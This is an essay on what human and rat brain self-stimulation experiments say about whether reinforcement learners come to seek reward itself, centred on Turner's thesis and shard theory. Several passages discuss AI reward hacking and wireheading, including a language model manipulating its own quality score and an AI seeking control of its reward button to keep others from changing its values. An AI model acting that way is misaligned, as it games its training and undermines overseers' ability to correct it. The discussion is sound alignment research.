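# Human brain self-stimulation as evidence on whether reinforcement learners seek reward itself

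## What would it mean for a reinforcement learner to seek reward itself?

Brain self-stimulation means pressing a button or lever to send electric current into one's own brain. James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University discovered in the early 1950s that rats will do this for hours, and from that decade on physicians let a few human patients do the same. In reinforcement learning, a numerical signal called reward makes the behaviour that led to it more or less likely. Engineers train artificial agents this way, and psychologists use the same ideas to describe how animals learn. People disagree about whether an animal, person or program shaped by reward would end up pursuing reward for its own sake or pursuing the things in the world that happened to bring it. The cases of patients who stimulated their own brains are among the few pieces of human evidence on this question.

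### The learning loop

An office worker who has just moved to a new town passes a pizza shop on her way home. At each moment she is in some situation (the street, the counter, a table with a slice on it). The whole loop is that she acts, her situation changes, and she sometimes gets a reward.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, builds the subject from a few parts. The policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions. For example, when she sees the shop, she goes in one evening out of five. The reward signal is the number that drives learning. When she bites into the slice, the taste triggers some event in her brain that plays the role of this number, which we can set at 10. Reward is not the same as pleasure, even if the two often occur together. A value estimate is a forecast of all the reward still to come from a given situation. Seeing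 the shop's sign gives her no reward, but it can have a high value because pizza tends to follow.

Learning runs on the gap between forecast and result, the reward prediction error. Suppose that on her first visit, with the slice in front of her, she expects 2 and gets 10. The error is +8. If she corrects half of the error each time, her estimate climbs from 2 to 6, then 8, then 9, while the errors shrink from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. The pizza is as good as ever and still yields 10. There is just less left to learn from it. The general form is

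δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) the value estimate for the situation she has left, V(s′) the estimate for the one she has entered, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later reward. The middle term is how value spreads backwards in time. Stepping from the street to the table brings no reward, but the table has a high value, so the error is positive and the estimate for the street goes up.

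Plenty happened before the bite. She turned down a particular street, noticed the sign, thought about phoning her sister, took out her wallet. Credit assignment is the process that decides which of these earlier thoughts and actions the reward strengthens. In one common family of algorithms, the policy gradient methods, the update is

θ ← θ + αδ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, such as connection strengths in a neural network, and α for the step size. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely in that situation. A positive error δ makes the policy more likely to repeat what she did, and a negative one makes it less likely. Reward enters this formula only through δ, where it helps to set the size and direction of the change to θ. The policy takes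 in a situation and puts out an action, and the reward need not be among its inputs.

### Earning reward, predicting it, wanting it

Saying that a reinforcement learner "maximizes reward" could mean that training selects behaviour that earns reward. After fifty evenings, the worker goes into the shop more often because going in led to the bite of pizza. This claim is about the training process, and the update rule makes it close to true by construction, at least when training goes well. The phrase could also mean that the trained agent predicts reward. The worker's estimates rise when she sees the shop's sign and drop when she sees a notice reading "closed". Or it could mean that the agent wants reward. In that case, the worker walks to the shop to get the reward signal, and would give up the pizza if she could have the signal without it.

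These claims are easy to confuse, partly because of the textbook vocabulary. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received number. An engineer can use this as advice on how to write down a task without taking a view about the finished agent's motives. Reading it as a description of those motives means making the wanting claim, which needs separate evidence.

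Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who doubts that training usually produces reward-seeking agents, proposed a test of the wanting claim. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, the office worker might have to choose between two rooms. In the first, she eats a pizza while a device blocks her reward signal. In the second, there is no pizza, but the signal fires as if she had eaten one. A reward optimizer would choose the second room. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly thinking about reward.

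An agent can earn reward and predict it well and still choose the pizza. Many artificial agents have two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates value, and the critic is used only to supply the errors during training. Suppose the worker is built like that, and her critic predicts the reward from each bite almost perfectly. Her actor has learned to respond to the sign, the smell of dough and the slice on the plate. It has strong tendencies toward pizza and none toward signals, so she opens the door to the pizza. The bite then brings a reward of 0 when she expected about 9, the error is sharply negative, and after enough evenings like this she stops coming. The test therefore has to look at her first choices after she knows what is behind the doors, before new learning has changed her, because a reward optimizer would switch as soon as it understood the situation, while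 a worker with trained habits would change only gradually.

Even if she always opens the door with the higher value estimate, she may not be seeking reward itself. If that estimate comes from the look and smell of pizza, the blocked pizza still gets a 9 and the empty room a 0. She would pick the empty room only if her forecast tracked the signal itself, wherever it came from, and her policy followed the forecast. Training might or might not produce that combination. We can't tell from ordinary evenings whether it did, because the pizza and the signal come together then.

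### An electrode in place of the pizza

An electrode can separate the two. A learner's reward channel is the physical route by which the reward signal is produced and reaches the learner, and wireheading is obtaining reward by acting directly on that channel. The word comes from science fiction, usually by way of Larry Niven. His 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, whose premise had laboratory precedents, concerns a man who has apparently starved to death while running current into the pleasure centre of his brain.

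James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek electrical stimulation of its brain. Norgren (2015), a former student of his, recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds had trained as a psychologist and was a beginner at brain surgery. He aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and hit the forebrain. An X-ray showed the tip in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, but the rat died before the tests were over and nobody recovered the brain to check. While it was alive, Olds gave it a brief current whenever it visited one corner of the enclosure, and it kept going back there. In Olds's own account, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the experimenters could steer the rat to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction. They then starved it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped track with food at both ends and the current available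 halfway down the right arm. It stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the food.

Milner built a lever box so that the rats could deliver the current themselves, and *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the results. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing the lever sent current to the electrode for three hours of testing and did nothing for another thirty minutes. The experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They counted a site as rewarding if that share was higher with the current on, and as punishing if it was lower. At many sites the current made no difference. At septal sites, Olds and Milner judged the control over the animal's behaviour "extreme". The first rat in the box pressed about once every five seconds.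 When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single free shock started it pressing again.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, mapped the effect more widely. Of 76 electrodes sampling the midbrain and forebrain, 36 produced approach and 11 produced avoidance. The rate of pressing depended heavily on the position of the electrode tip, and some of the highest rates came from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst.

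| Electrode site in Olds's rats | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No rewarding current (after the first hour) | about 5 or fewer |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Whether the rats became sated also depended on the electrode site. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when Olds gave it 24 hours. Any rate quoted for wireheading in animals is therefore specific to an electrode site.

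Olds had hungry rats run a maze for current, to address the suspicion that the current merely forces the paw down or that a bored rat in a small box will press anything. The rats' first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and finally 12. They were evidently running towards something they expected. In another apparatus, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next few stimulations. Well-fed rats put up with more painful shocks for current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

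### The rats that starved

In the version of this work that most people know, the rat dies or nearly dies. *From Reward to Anhedonia*, a 2023 review, describes rats that lost interest in food and sleep and pulled the lever up to 2,000 times an hour until they were completely exhausted. Teaching material from ENS Lyon, a French university, describes a rat with a septal electrode that no longer takes the time to eat. The story is based on real experiments, but they came about a decade after the discovery and used unusual feeding arrangements.

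In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) made food-deprived rats choose between pressing a bar for food and receiving electrical stimulation of the brain. Some of the rats starved themselves. In the same year, Spies offered hungry rats a series of choices between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation even after long deprivation, while rats with electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference.

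In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave rats 30 minutes a day to get all their food, or in another phase all their water, by pressing a lever. For four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered brain stimulation during the same half hour. A rat that spent the whole session pressing for stimulation got no food until the next day. Eight of the 16 rats cut their pressing for food to less than half of its earlier rate and did not recover over the four days. The same eight neglected water. Seven of them had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and one had its electrode in the nearby ventral tegmental area. The other eight, including all three with septal electrodes, went on feeding themselves.

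That last detail is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a rat too busy stimulating its septum to eat. The first rat did pass up food, and its electrode was probably near the septum, but that was in a brief test on a track. Sustained self-starvation occurs mainly with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Rossi and Stutz could not tell whether the site itself mattered or only the strength of the reward, because the rats that starved also pressed faster to begin with.

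The experimenters ruled out the explanation that the current simply switches hunger off. They recorded when each rat had stimulated itself and later delivered the same pattern of current while only the food lever worked. The rats pressed for food as much as before, so the current interfered with their eating only when they had to work for the current.

In a long session with no daily deadline, at least one rat survived while pressing a lever for brain stimulation at a high rate. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave the rat continuous access to the lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or roughly 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. It must have been drinking, and presumably eating, because a rat cannot survive 20 days without water.

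Even the starving rats did not face quite the same choice as in Turner's two doors. Food in these experiments still carried its normal reward, so the rats were choosing a larger and more immediate reward over a smaller one. Nobody offered them food with the reward signal blocked, and nobody could explain the apparatus to them. A rat that presses the lever because pressing has been heavily reinforced behaves much like a rat that seeks the reward itself, so counting lever presses does not distinguish the two.

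A person who can press a button to stimulate their own brain seems to offer a cleaner case. The patient can know that the button acts on the brain and improves nothing else in their life. If the current supplies reward, it does so without food or any other usual source of reward. The patient also has other things to care about, and can say afterwards why they pressed or stopped. On the simplest reading, a reward optimizer would keep pressing for as long as the current flows, while someone who mainly cares about other things would try the button for a while and then stop.

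## How is the patients' restraint used to argue that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal?

Turner made his case in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is about artificial agents, but it relies on examples of people and explains why they usually do not wirehead. A patient who can stimulate their own brain by pressing a button, but puts the button down, looks like a good example of what he describes.

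Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He says he held the opposite view when he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He objects that many people take the textbook talk of maximizing reward as a description of what a trained agent pursues. He also argues that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for changing the agent than as a measure of how good outcomes are. The patients are relevant only to the claim about what agents come to value.

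### What a reward strengthens

When the office worker bites into her pizza, credit assignment can strengthen the thoughts that led her there. In Turner's example, she may have thought that she would enjoy an evening with her friends or that a place nearby sold pizza, and neither thought is about reward.

A toy policy shows the arithmetic. Suppose her decision to enter the shop depends on two thoughts, "the pizza shop is nearby" (x₁) and "this will set off my reward signal" (x₂). Each x is 1 if she has the thought and 0 if she doesn't. The probability of entering is π = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where the weights w say how much each thought influences her and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When she goes in, the policy gradient update for each weight comes out as

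Δwᵢ = αδ(1 − π)xᵢ

Both weights start at 0, so π is 0.5. The step size α is 0.1 and the reward prediction error δ is 8. If she thought only about the shop, w₁ rises by 0.4 and w₂ stays at 0, because x₂ is 0. The next time she thinks of the shop nearby, she has about a 60% chance of going in. If she had both thoughts, both weights rise by 0.4, and she has moved towards acting for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that someone who keeps thinking about their reward circuitry while eating pizza will become more of a reward optimizer, though the ordinary thoughts about the shop gain strength at the same time.

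What a learner comes to value therefore depends heavily on what it was already thinking. When it was suggested that an agent might think about reward from the start, Turner replied by imagining a robot that puts away trash in a blue room. It could in principle think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, pick up the trash", and training would strengthen that thought too. Nobody worries about this, and in 2022 he saw no more reason to expect early thoughts about reward than early thoughts about blue walls. He also suspects that training extends an agent's existing concepts more easily than it builds unrelated ones. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

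Suppose a human trains this robot by pressing a reward button whenever trash goes into the can, and the robot eventually works out what the button does. Turner suggests calling the signal a "cognition-updater" instead of "reward", because the word "reward" has pleasant associations. In these terms, the robot knows that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future. Its training has given it tendencies to find, grab and bin trash, and none of these gives it a reason to want to press the button more often.

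This argument is weaker for real networks than for the toy policy, whose two thoughts were fixed in advance. A real network forms its own internal features during training, and a feature with almost no influence today can gain influence later. Turner originally wrote that agents that do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, since credit assignment would have nothing to reinforce. He later replaced this with a weaker claim about which outcome is more likely. He now says that a network could turn a mere prediction of reward into a motive, but that its values might also develop in other ways, and that the most direct route to reward optimization starts from an agent that already acts for reward. In November 2022 he also withdrew the general statement that reward only reinforces computations that already exist.

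### Why the theorems do not settle it

Reinforcement learning has theorems under which the learner ends up with the policy that collects the most reward, and these might seem to decide the matter against Turner. His example is value iteration, a procedure that keeps a table of value estimates and repeatedly updates each situation from its neighbours:

V(s) ← maxₐ [r + γV(s′)]

Suppose a drug on the other side of the world yields a reward of 1,000, getting there takes 100 steps, and γ is 0.99. After enough updates, the office worker's value for setting off is about 366, far more than for a single pizza. Under a policy that follows the table, she goes to the airport. If the theorem applied to people, Turner says, their learning algorithm could force them to become drug addicts.

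Turner thinks the guarantee does not apply, because it assumes exploration that no sensible agent does. He argues that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, and that one that avoids trying dangerous things will also avoid trying wireheading. But value iteration computes from a complete map of situations and rewards, so it does not need to explore. The requirement to keep trying every action applies to algorithms that have to learn without such a map. This matters for Turner's argument because an agent with a good enough map could work out that the drug is worth 366 without trying it. Critics of the essay also pointed out that some people do travel for drugs.

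The point about exploration may explain why people do not go looking for a wire in the first place, but it does not help explain the patients' restraint, because a physician had already switched on the current for them. Turner writes that if an AI happens to hit its reward button early in training, credit assignment will make it more likely to hit the button again. He advises keeping the button away until the AI can model what the button does to it, and he compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

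### Selection for whatever comes with reward

Another objection to Turner is that training keeps whatever behaviour gets high reward, so it must eventually favour agents that aim at reward. Turner first answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care about doing so. The example shows that being selected for something does not imply wanting it, though it leaves open how often the two go together.

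He then considers what else the training selects for. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that seeks reward, one that seeks the goal and one that seeks red things all behave identically and get the same score. Selecting for reward therefore selects equally strongly for everything that reliably comes with it, and does not favor the agent that cares about reward.

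This holds only while reward and the things that accompany it occur together. Critics replied that they seldom do so perfectly. If a botched job still gets a high score in some training situations, an agent that picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will outscore one that tries to do the job, and training will favor it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a clear case, in which an agent has to write good summaries but can also influence how their quality is measured. It can raise its reward either by writing better summaries or by manipulating the score.

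For most of a patient's life, reward came with things such as food, company and sleep, much as the goal came with the red object. The electrode separated reward from these things only in adulthood, after the patient's habits and attachments had formed. If Turner is right about selection, the patient's earlier life gives no special reason to expect either that the person will want the signal or that they won't, so a test that distinguishes the two is useful.

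### Declining the button to protect other goals

Turner argues that training need not produce a desire for reward, and further that an agent with other goals will often have a reason to avoid the button.

If the trash robot plans ahead and cares about trash getting put away, it will foresee that each press of the reward button would strengthen its tendency to press. Enough presses would make it care about the button and leave the trash where it is. That is a bad result by its present standards, so it does not press. The same reasoning works for nearly any goal, because an agent that has stopped caring about something will usually do less for it. Turner thinks this is why people usually do not wirehead. They have learned to care about things such as their dogs, so they do not want to become the person wireheading would make them.

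The argument applies only to an agent that has formed other goals before it encounters the button, understands what pressing it will do, and cares enough about its future conduct to resist. It also addresses only the desire for reward as a motive for using the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI might well want control of the button so that nobody else could use it to change its values. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, because such an AI would be seeking power over its own training rather than reward.

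People might also refuse to wirehead because they want as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime. Someone who does nothing but press a button is helpless and may not live long, so wireheading could reduce their total pleasure. The refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether people are protecting their future pleasure or other things they care about, such as their dogs.

Pressing a button sparingly in a hospital is also very different from refusing a wire for life. A patient who expects the doctors to take the button back at the end of an afternoon has little reason to fear that it will change their values. If such a patient stops early, the explanation may be more ordinary, such as hunger or only mild interest in the current. Goal protection would better explain a patient who stopped because they felt the stimulation beginning to control them.

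### How far Turner takes it

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. Model-free learners act from trained tendencies instead of planning with a model of the world. Turner expects to draw similar conclusions about many model-based systems, which do plan with such a model, and thinks the deciding factor is probably how much of the agent's computation is search at the moment of choice. AIXI is the extreme case, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward channel and wirehead forever, but he denies that real training produces anything close to it.

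The restriction matters here because people plan, at least when a decision is important. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that a planning agent generally has a goal, but that the goal is generally not to maximize the reward signal. That would extend Turner's conclusion to planners. However, *Reward button alignment* predicts that a brain-like AI whose reward comes from a physical button on a wall will generally want the button pressed, as a person wants another dose of an addictive drug. The two predictions are compatible if the AI comes to want the press itself, an event in the world that has always preceded reward. But it would be hard to distinguish such an agent from a reward seeker by watching it press the button.

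Turner also agrees that some people value reward for its own sake. He calls this the strongest evidence he knows of for agents that do so, since people are probably reinforcement learners in the appropriate ways. He thinks some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly. He expects reward to be a secondary motive in generally intelligent agents, one that forms after the agent has learned to care about other things. The critics' examples of food, drugs and social status cast doubt on the claim that reward is secondary. Turner answered the food example by saying that most people do not organize their lives around eating well.

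In a footnote, he says he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is close to the office worker's choice between two rooms, and most people would be choosing the room that counts against the thesis. The thesis survives only because pleasure and the reward signal may be different things, and he says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error in the brain. A patient may therefore press for pleasure without seeking reward, or stop because the pleasure was slight without having turned reward down.

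The latest change concerns the blue room. Developers of language models first train them to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and only then apply reinforcement learning. The text includes a great deal about rewards, graders and tests. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. In the toy policy, x₂ is then already 1 when the first reward arrives. Turner concluded that experiments would have to settle the question.

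An adult patient resembles the pretrained model more than the robot in the blue room. Someone who has been told that the button acts on their brain, and who has a lifetime of experience with pleasure and buttons, can think about what the current will do before first pressing the button. If such thoughts are the main route to reward optimization, the patients could have taken that route from the start. This makes their restraint more interesting than restraint in a learner that had never thought of the idea.

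### Shard theory

Turner's essay is part of a larger project that he and Pope began at about the same time. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, summarizes their view that human values are influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, this triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has something like a friendship shard, which affects what they do when friends are around or when a plan involves them.

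Shards can conflict, and Turner and Pope describe the outcome as a kind of bidding. A child who has often got reward from drinking juice has a juice shard, which adds support to plans the child expects to lead to juice and may count against plans that do not. The child follows the plan with the most support overall. Reward also built a person's attachments to friends, children, work or dogs, but hardly any of these shards is about reward. A plan to spend the rest of one's life pressing a button would therefore get little support from them and a lot of opposition.

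David Udell's *Shard Theory* describes a research programme that tries to explain how a learner's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns, and that makes predictions about both artificial learners and people. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced its interview with Pope by saying that the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. What people do when they can access their own reward therefore bears directly on the theory. If they mostly leave it alone, that supports the theory and raises hopes for artificial learners trained in a similar way.

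Readers who liked the theory said it was the first good explanation they had seen of how people avoid wireheading. Others questioned whether people do avoid it, since billions spend hours a day on social media, television and games, and some become addicted to fentanyl. They argued that a theory of human values should explain why one person succumbs and another does not, and that pointing to shards in general doesn't explain this. A defender answered that literal wireheading is still absent, since millions of people have heard of it and none is known to have had a wire put in for fun.

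That answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone has ever been in a position to say yes. Having a wire put in requires expensive, dangerous brain surgery and a surgeon willing to do it. The electrode patients were in that position, or nearly so, since the wire was already in place and they only had to press.

### From people in general to the patients

Turner himself does not make this move. His essay appeals to the general fact that people usually do not wirehead, and does not cite the electrode patients. No other shard theorist appears to have cited them for this purpose either. The patients do come up in online discussions of wireheading, usually with the claim that they did not press themselves to exhaustion as rats did, except for some who were depressed or otherwise suffering. The argument from the patients to artificial learners is therefore a reconstruction, which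 puts the clinical cases in the place of Turner's general observation. It has four premises:

1. The patients pressed with restraint.
2. The current delivered reward.
3. A reward seeker would have pressed without restraint.
4. Humans resemble artificial learners in the relevant way.

The first three premises imply that the patients were not reward seekers, even though reward had shaped them all their lives. Together with the fourth, they imply that we should expect the same of artificial learners that are trained with reward and then get access to the button.

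The argument requires that the patients themselves chose to hold back. A low count of presses is weak evidence of that if the equipment limited the dose, the session was short or a doctor took the button away. Most of the patients must also have shown restraint. One patient who pressed compulsively would not refute Turner, who already grants that some people value reward strongly, but if many did, there would be no general restraint to explain.

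"Reward" here means the learning signal, so a patient's report that the current felt good is not enough to show that it delivered reward. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Wireheading* mentions evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct, and that most imagined forms of wireheading would make people want to continue without making them happy. A current could also feel pleasant while teaching the brain almost nothing, and a patient who stopped pressing the button for it would have given up some pleasure but almost no reward. The signal's strength matters too, because even an agent that seeks only reward has no reason to keep pressing a button that gives less reward than eating lunch.

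The argument depends mostly on the claim that an agent seeking reward would press without restraint. Like the starving rats, the patients never faced the office worker's choice between two rooms, since a patient who put the button down and went to lunch would still get whatever reward lunch normally brings. A reward seeker might also stop because the effect wears off, because pressing becomes uncomfortable, or to stay healthy and collect more reward later.

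How strongly restraint counts against a patient being a reward seeker depends on how likely a reward seeker would be to show it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being a reward seeker, and that patients who are not reward seekers show restraint 80% of the time. If reward seekers show restraint only 10% of the time, seeing restraint lowers the probability that the patient is one from 50% to about 11%. If they show it 60% of the time, the probability falls only to about 43%. The 80% figure needs support as well, because a learner that does not seek reward could still press often out of reinforced habit.

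Humans and artificial learners have to be alike in the features Turner's argument depends on, including how reward changes the learner, the order in which it acquires its goals and encounters the button, and its understanding of what the button does. Some critics doubt that reinforcement learning explains most of what people want, citing the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed. Turner also limited his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, whereas a patient who knows what the electrode does and thinks about whether to press is planning. The patients are therefore a better test of the broader claim about planning agents, which Turner holds with less confidence, than of the narrower one he set out to defend.

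## How restrained were the patients?

The argument from the patients assumes that they pressed with restraint. To check this for a patient, we need to know how long they had the button, how often they pressed it, and whether they stopped by choice or because somebody took it away. Published accounts rarely give all of this. The two patients whose use we know most about also used the current most compulsively.

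Nearly all of the early cases come from one programme. Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949, and began putting electrodes deep into patients' brains the following year. The work lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*). Hooper and Teresi (1986) count 26 in the first two years, in *The Orgasmic Brain*, an excerpt from *The Three-Pound Universe*. Some patients had epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or pain that nothing else relieved, but most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath thought that the main defect in schizophrenia was an inability to feel pleasure. He hoped to correct it by electrically stimulating the septal area, close to where Olds's first rat probably had its electrode.

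Most of the hundred patients probably never held a button, which leaves a small sample for judging restraint. In one of Heath's films, from 1969, a technician in the next room sets the current while the patient, who can't hear him, wonders aloud why she is laughing. From 1976 Heath also implanted a "brain pacemaker" on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which automatically delivered five minutes of current every ten minutes. The seventy-odd patients who received one couldn't control the current, so their behavior isn't evidence about restraint. The neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge write in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* that Heath gave buttons to "a handful" of patients, and that some of them felt the urge to press quite often.

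### One lever, one button and eight electrodes

M. P. Bishop, S. Thomas Elder and Heath published a self-stimulation experiment in *Science* in 1963. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes their subject as a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia who had electrodes in eight brain structures. These included the septal area, the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the head of the caudate nucleus, which helps to control movement and habits. The experimenters had labelled the electrodes as "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave the man a lever and a button, each of which switched on one electrode. During the experiment, they changed which electrode each control activated and adjusted the settings of the current.

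This is a sensible way to find out whether a person's pressing follows the wiring, as an animal's does. It is a poor way to find out whether he will leave a good button alone, because the button keeps changing. Suppose he presses the lever briskly for ten minutes and then stops. He may have had enough, or the experimenters may have moved the lever to a duller electrode. Koivuniemi and Otto say that the current clearly influenced his behaviour, but they give no press counts. Bishop, Elder and Heath (1964), in *Attempted control of operant behavior in man with intracranial self-stimulation*, returned to the subject the next year, and control was again what they were after. (Operant behaviour is behaviour that becomes more or less frequent depending on its consequences.)

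This man may also not have known what the lever and button did. Koivuniemi and Otto point out that the 1963 article never says that he consented or understood the purpose of the experiment, and that it calls him "clearly nonnormal". If he took the lever for a game or a medical test, his pressing is weak evidence of what people do when they know they have access to their own reward channel.

### Seventeen weeks with a counter

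Heath described two more patients in the same year in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. One was a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. His case comes closest to a fair test of restraint. He had his own small stimulator with several buttons, each connected to a different point in his brain. A built-in counter recorded how often he used each button over seventeen weeks, which is far longer than any laboratory session and long enough for the novelty to wear off.

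José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who also implanted electrodes in patients, summarized the results in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969). The man used a septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

Delgado does not mention any neglect of food or family, or any struggle over the device. We would expect somebody to have mentioned it if the man had worn himself out with the device, so this is some evidence, though not strong, that he kept his use within bounds. Delgado gives the ranking of the buttons but not the totals, so we do not know how much the man pressed. The septal button could have ranked first whether he pressed it ten times a day, which comes to 1,190 presses over seventeen weeks, or a thousand times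 a day.

The medical benefit also complicates the evidence. A man who falls asleep without warning has a good practical reason to press a button that keeps him awake. He might press it often on days when he is sleepy and seldom on days when he isn't, so the number of presses would be weak evidence of how he felt about the stimulation itself.

The other patient had psychomotor epilepsy, an older name for seizures that cloud awareness and can set off automatic movements. This patient also enjoyed the septal button and pressed it at the highest rate of any button. The patient said it often brought on sexual thoughts. Delgado doesn't say how long the patient had access or what the rate was.

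Neither patient is a good example of sparing use, judging by the conclusions of Heath, their physician. He says in the abstract of his paper that his data show patients may press very often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". He was interested in why people pressed so much when the effect was not simply pleasant, so anyone who cites these two patients for restraint has to explain his emphasis on frequent pressing.

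### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known subject was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that hospitals had repeatedly admitted him for suicidal depression and that his doctors found he had temporal lobe epilepsy. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* reports that he had a history of drug abuse and was in police custody for marijuana possession when he agreed to take part. Heath set out to treat B-19's depression and also to change his sexual orientation, since American psychiatry then classed homosexuality as an illness.

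B-19 had electrodes in several brain regions, including the septal area. For limited periods, Heath gave him a unit with buttons for stimulating these regions, and he soon concentrated on the septal area. He reported pleasure, alertness, a feeling of warmth or good will, and sexual arousal.

Secondary accounts disagree about how often B-19 stimulated himself. Heath gave his own figures in *Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man*, one of his two 1972 papers on the case. As quoted in Scientific American, the paper reports that B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one session, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third. According to the article, the session with 1,200 stimulations lasted three hours. Kringelbach and Berridge give the same length for the session with 1,500, so it is reasonable to assume that all three lasted about that long.

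Gizmodo's *What's It Really Like To Have Your Pleasure Center Stimulated?* reports 850 presses in three hours, citing a popular book, John McQuaid's *Tasty*. Hooper and Teresi say the patient felt impelled to press about 1,500 times an hour.

| Version | Presses per hour | One press every |
|---|---|---|
| Heath's paper: 900 in a session | 300 | 12 seconds |
| Heath's paper: 1,200 in a session | 400 | 9 seconds |
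| Heath's paper: 1,500 in a session | 500 | 7 seconds |
| Gizmodo: 850 in three hours | 283 | 13 seconds |
| Hooper and Teresi: 1,500 an hour | 1,500 | 2.4 seconds |

Heath's figures are the ones to use. The hourly rate in Hooper and Teresi would make 4,500 presses in a three-hour session, three times the highest number he reported. Most likely somebody misreported a session total as an hourly rate, either in the interview or when writing it up. The figure of 850 doesn't match any of the three sessions, although it is close to the lowest.

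B-19's top pressing rate was about half that of Olds's rat with a septal electrode, but he pressed more times in three hours than the rat did in 24. The comparison is rough, since it involves one man and one rat, and the currents were surely different. Still, the usual contrast between compulsive rats and moderate people doesn't hold for this electrode site.

The staff ended the sessions, and Heath wrote that B-19 protested each time they took the unit away. In a passage that BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* quotes, Moan and Heath describe "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and say that they had to disconnect him despite his "vigorous protests". Because the staff stopped him, the fact that his totals never went beyond 1,500 doesn't show that he had a natural limit.

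He may have pressed the button more often than he would have with permanent access. Someone who expects to lose the unit in three hours has a reason to use it while he can. With permanent access, he might have slowed down after a week, or he might have continued at the same rate for longer. We can't tell which from Heath's sessions.

### Where the belief in restraint comes from

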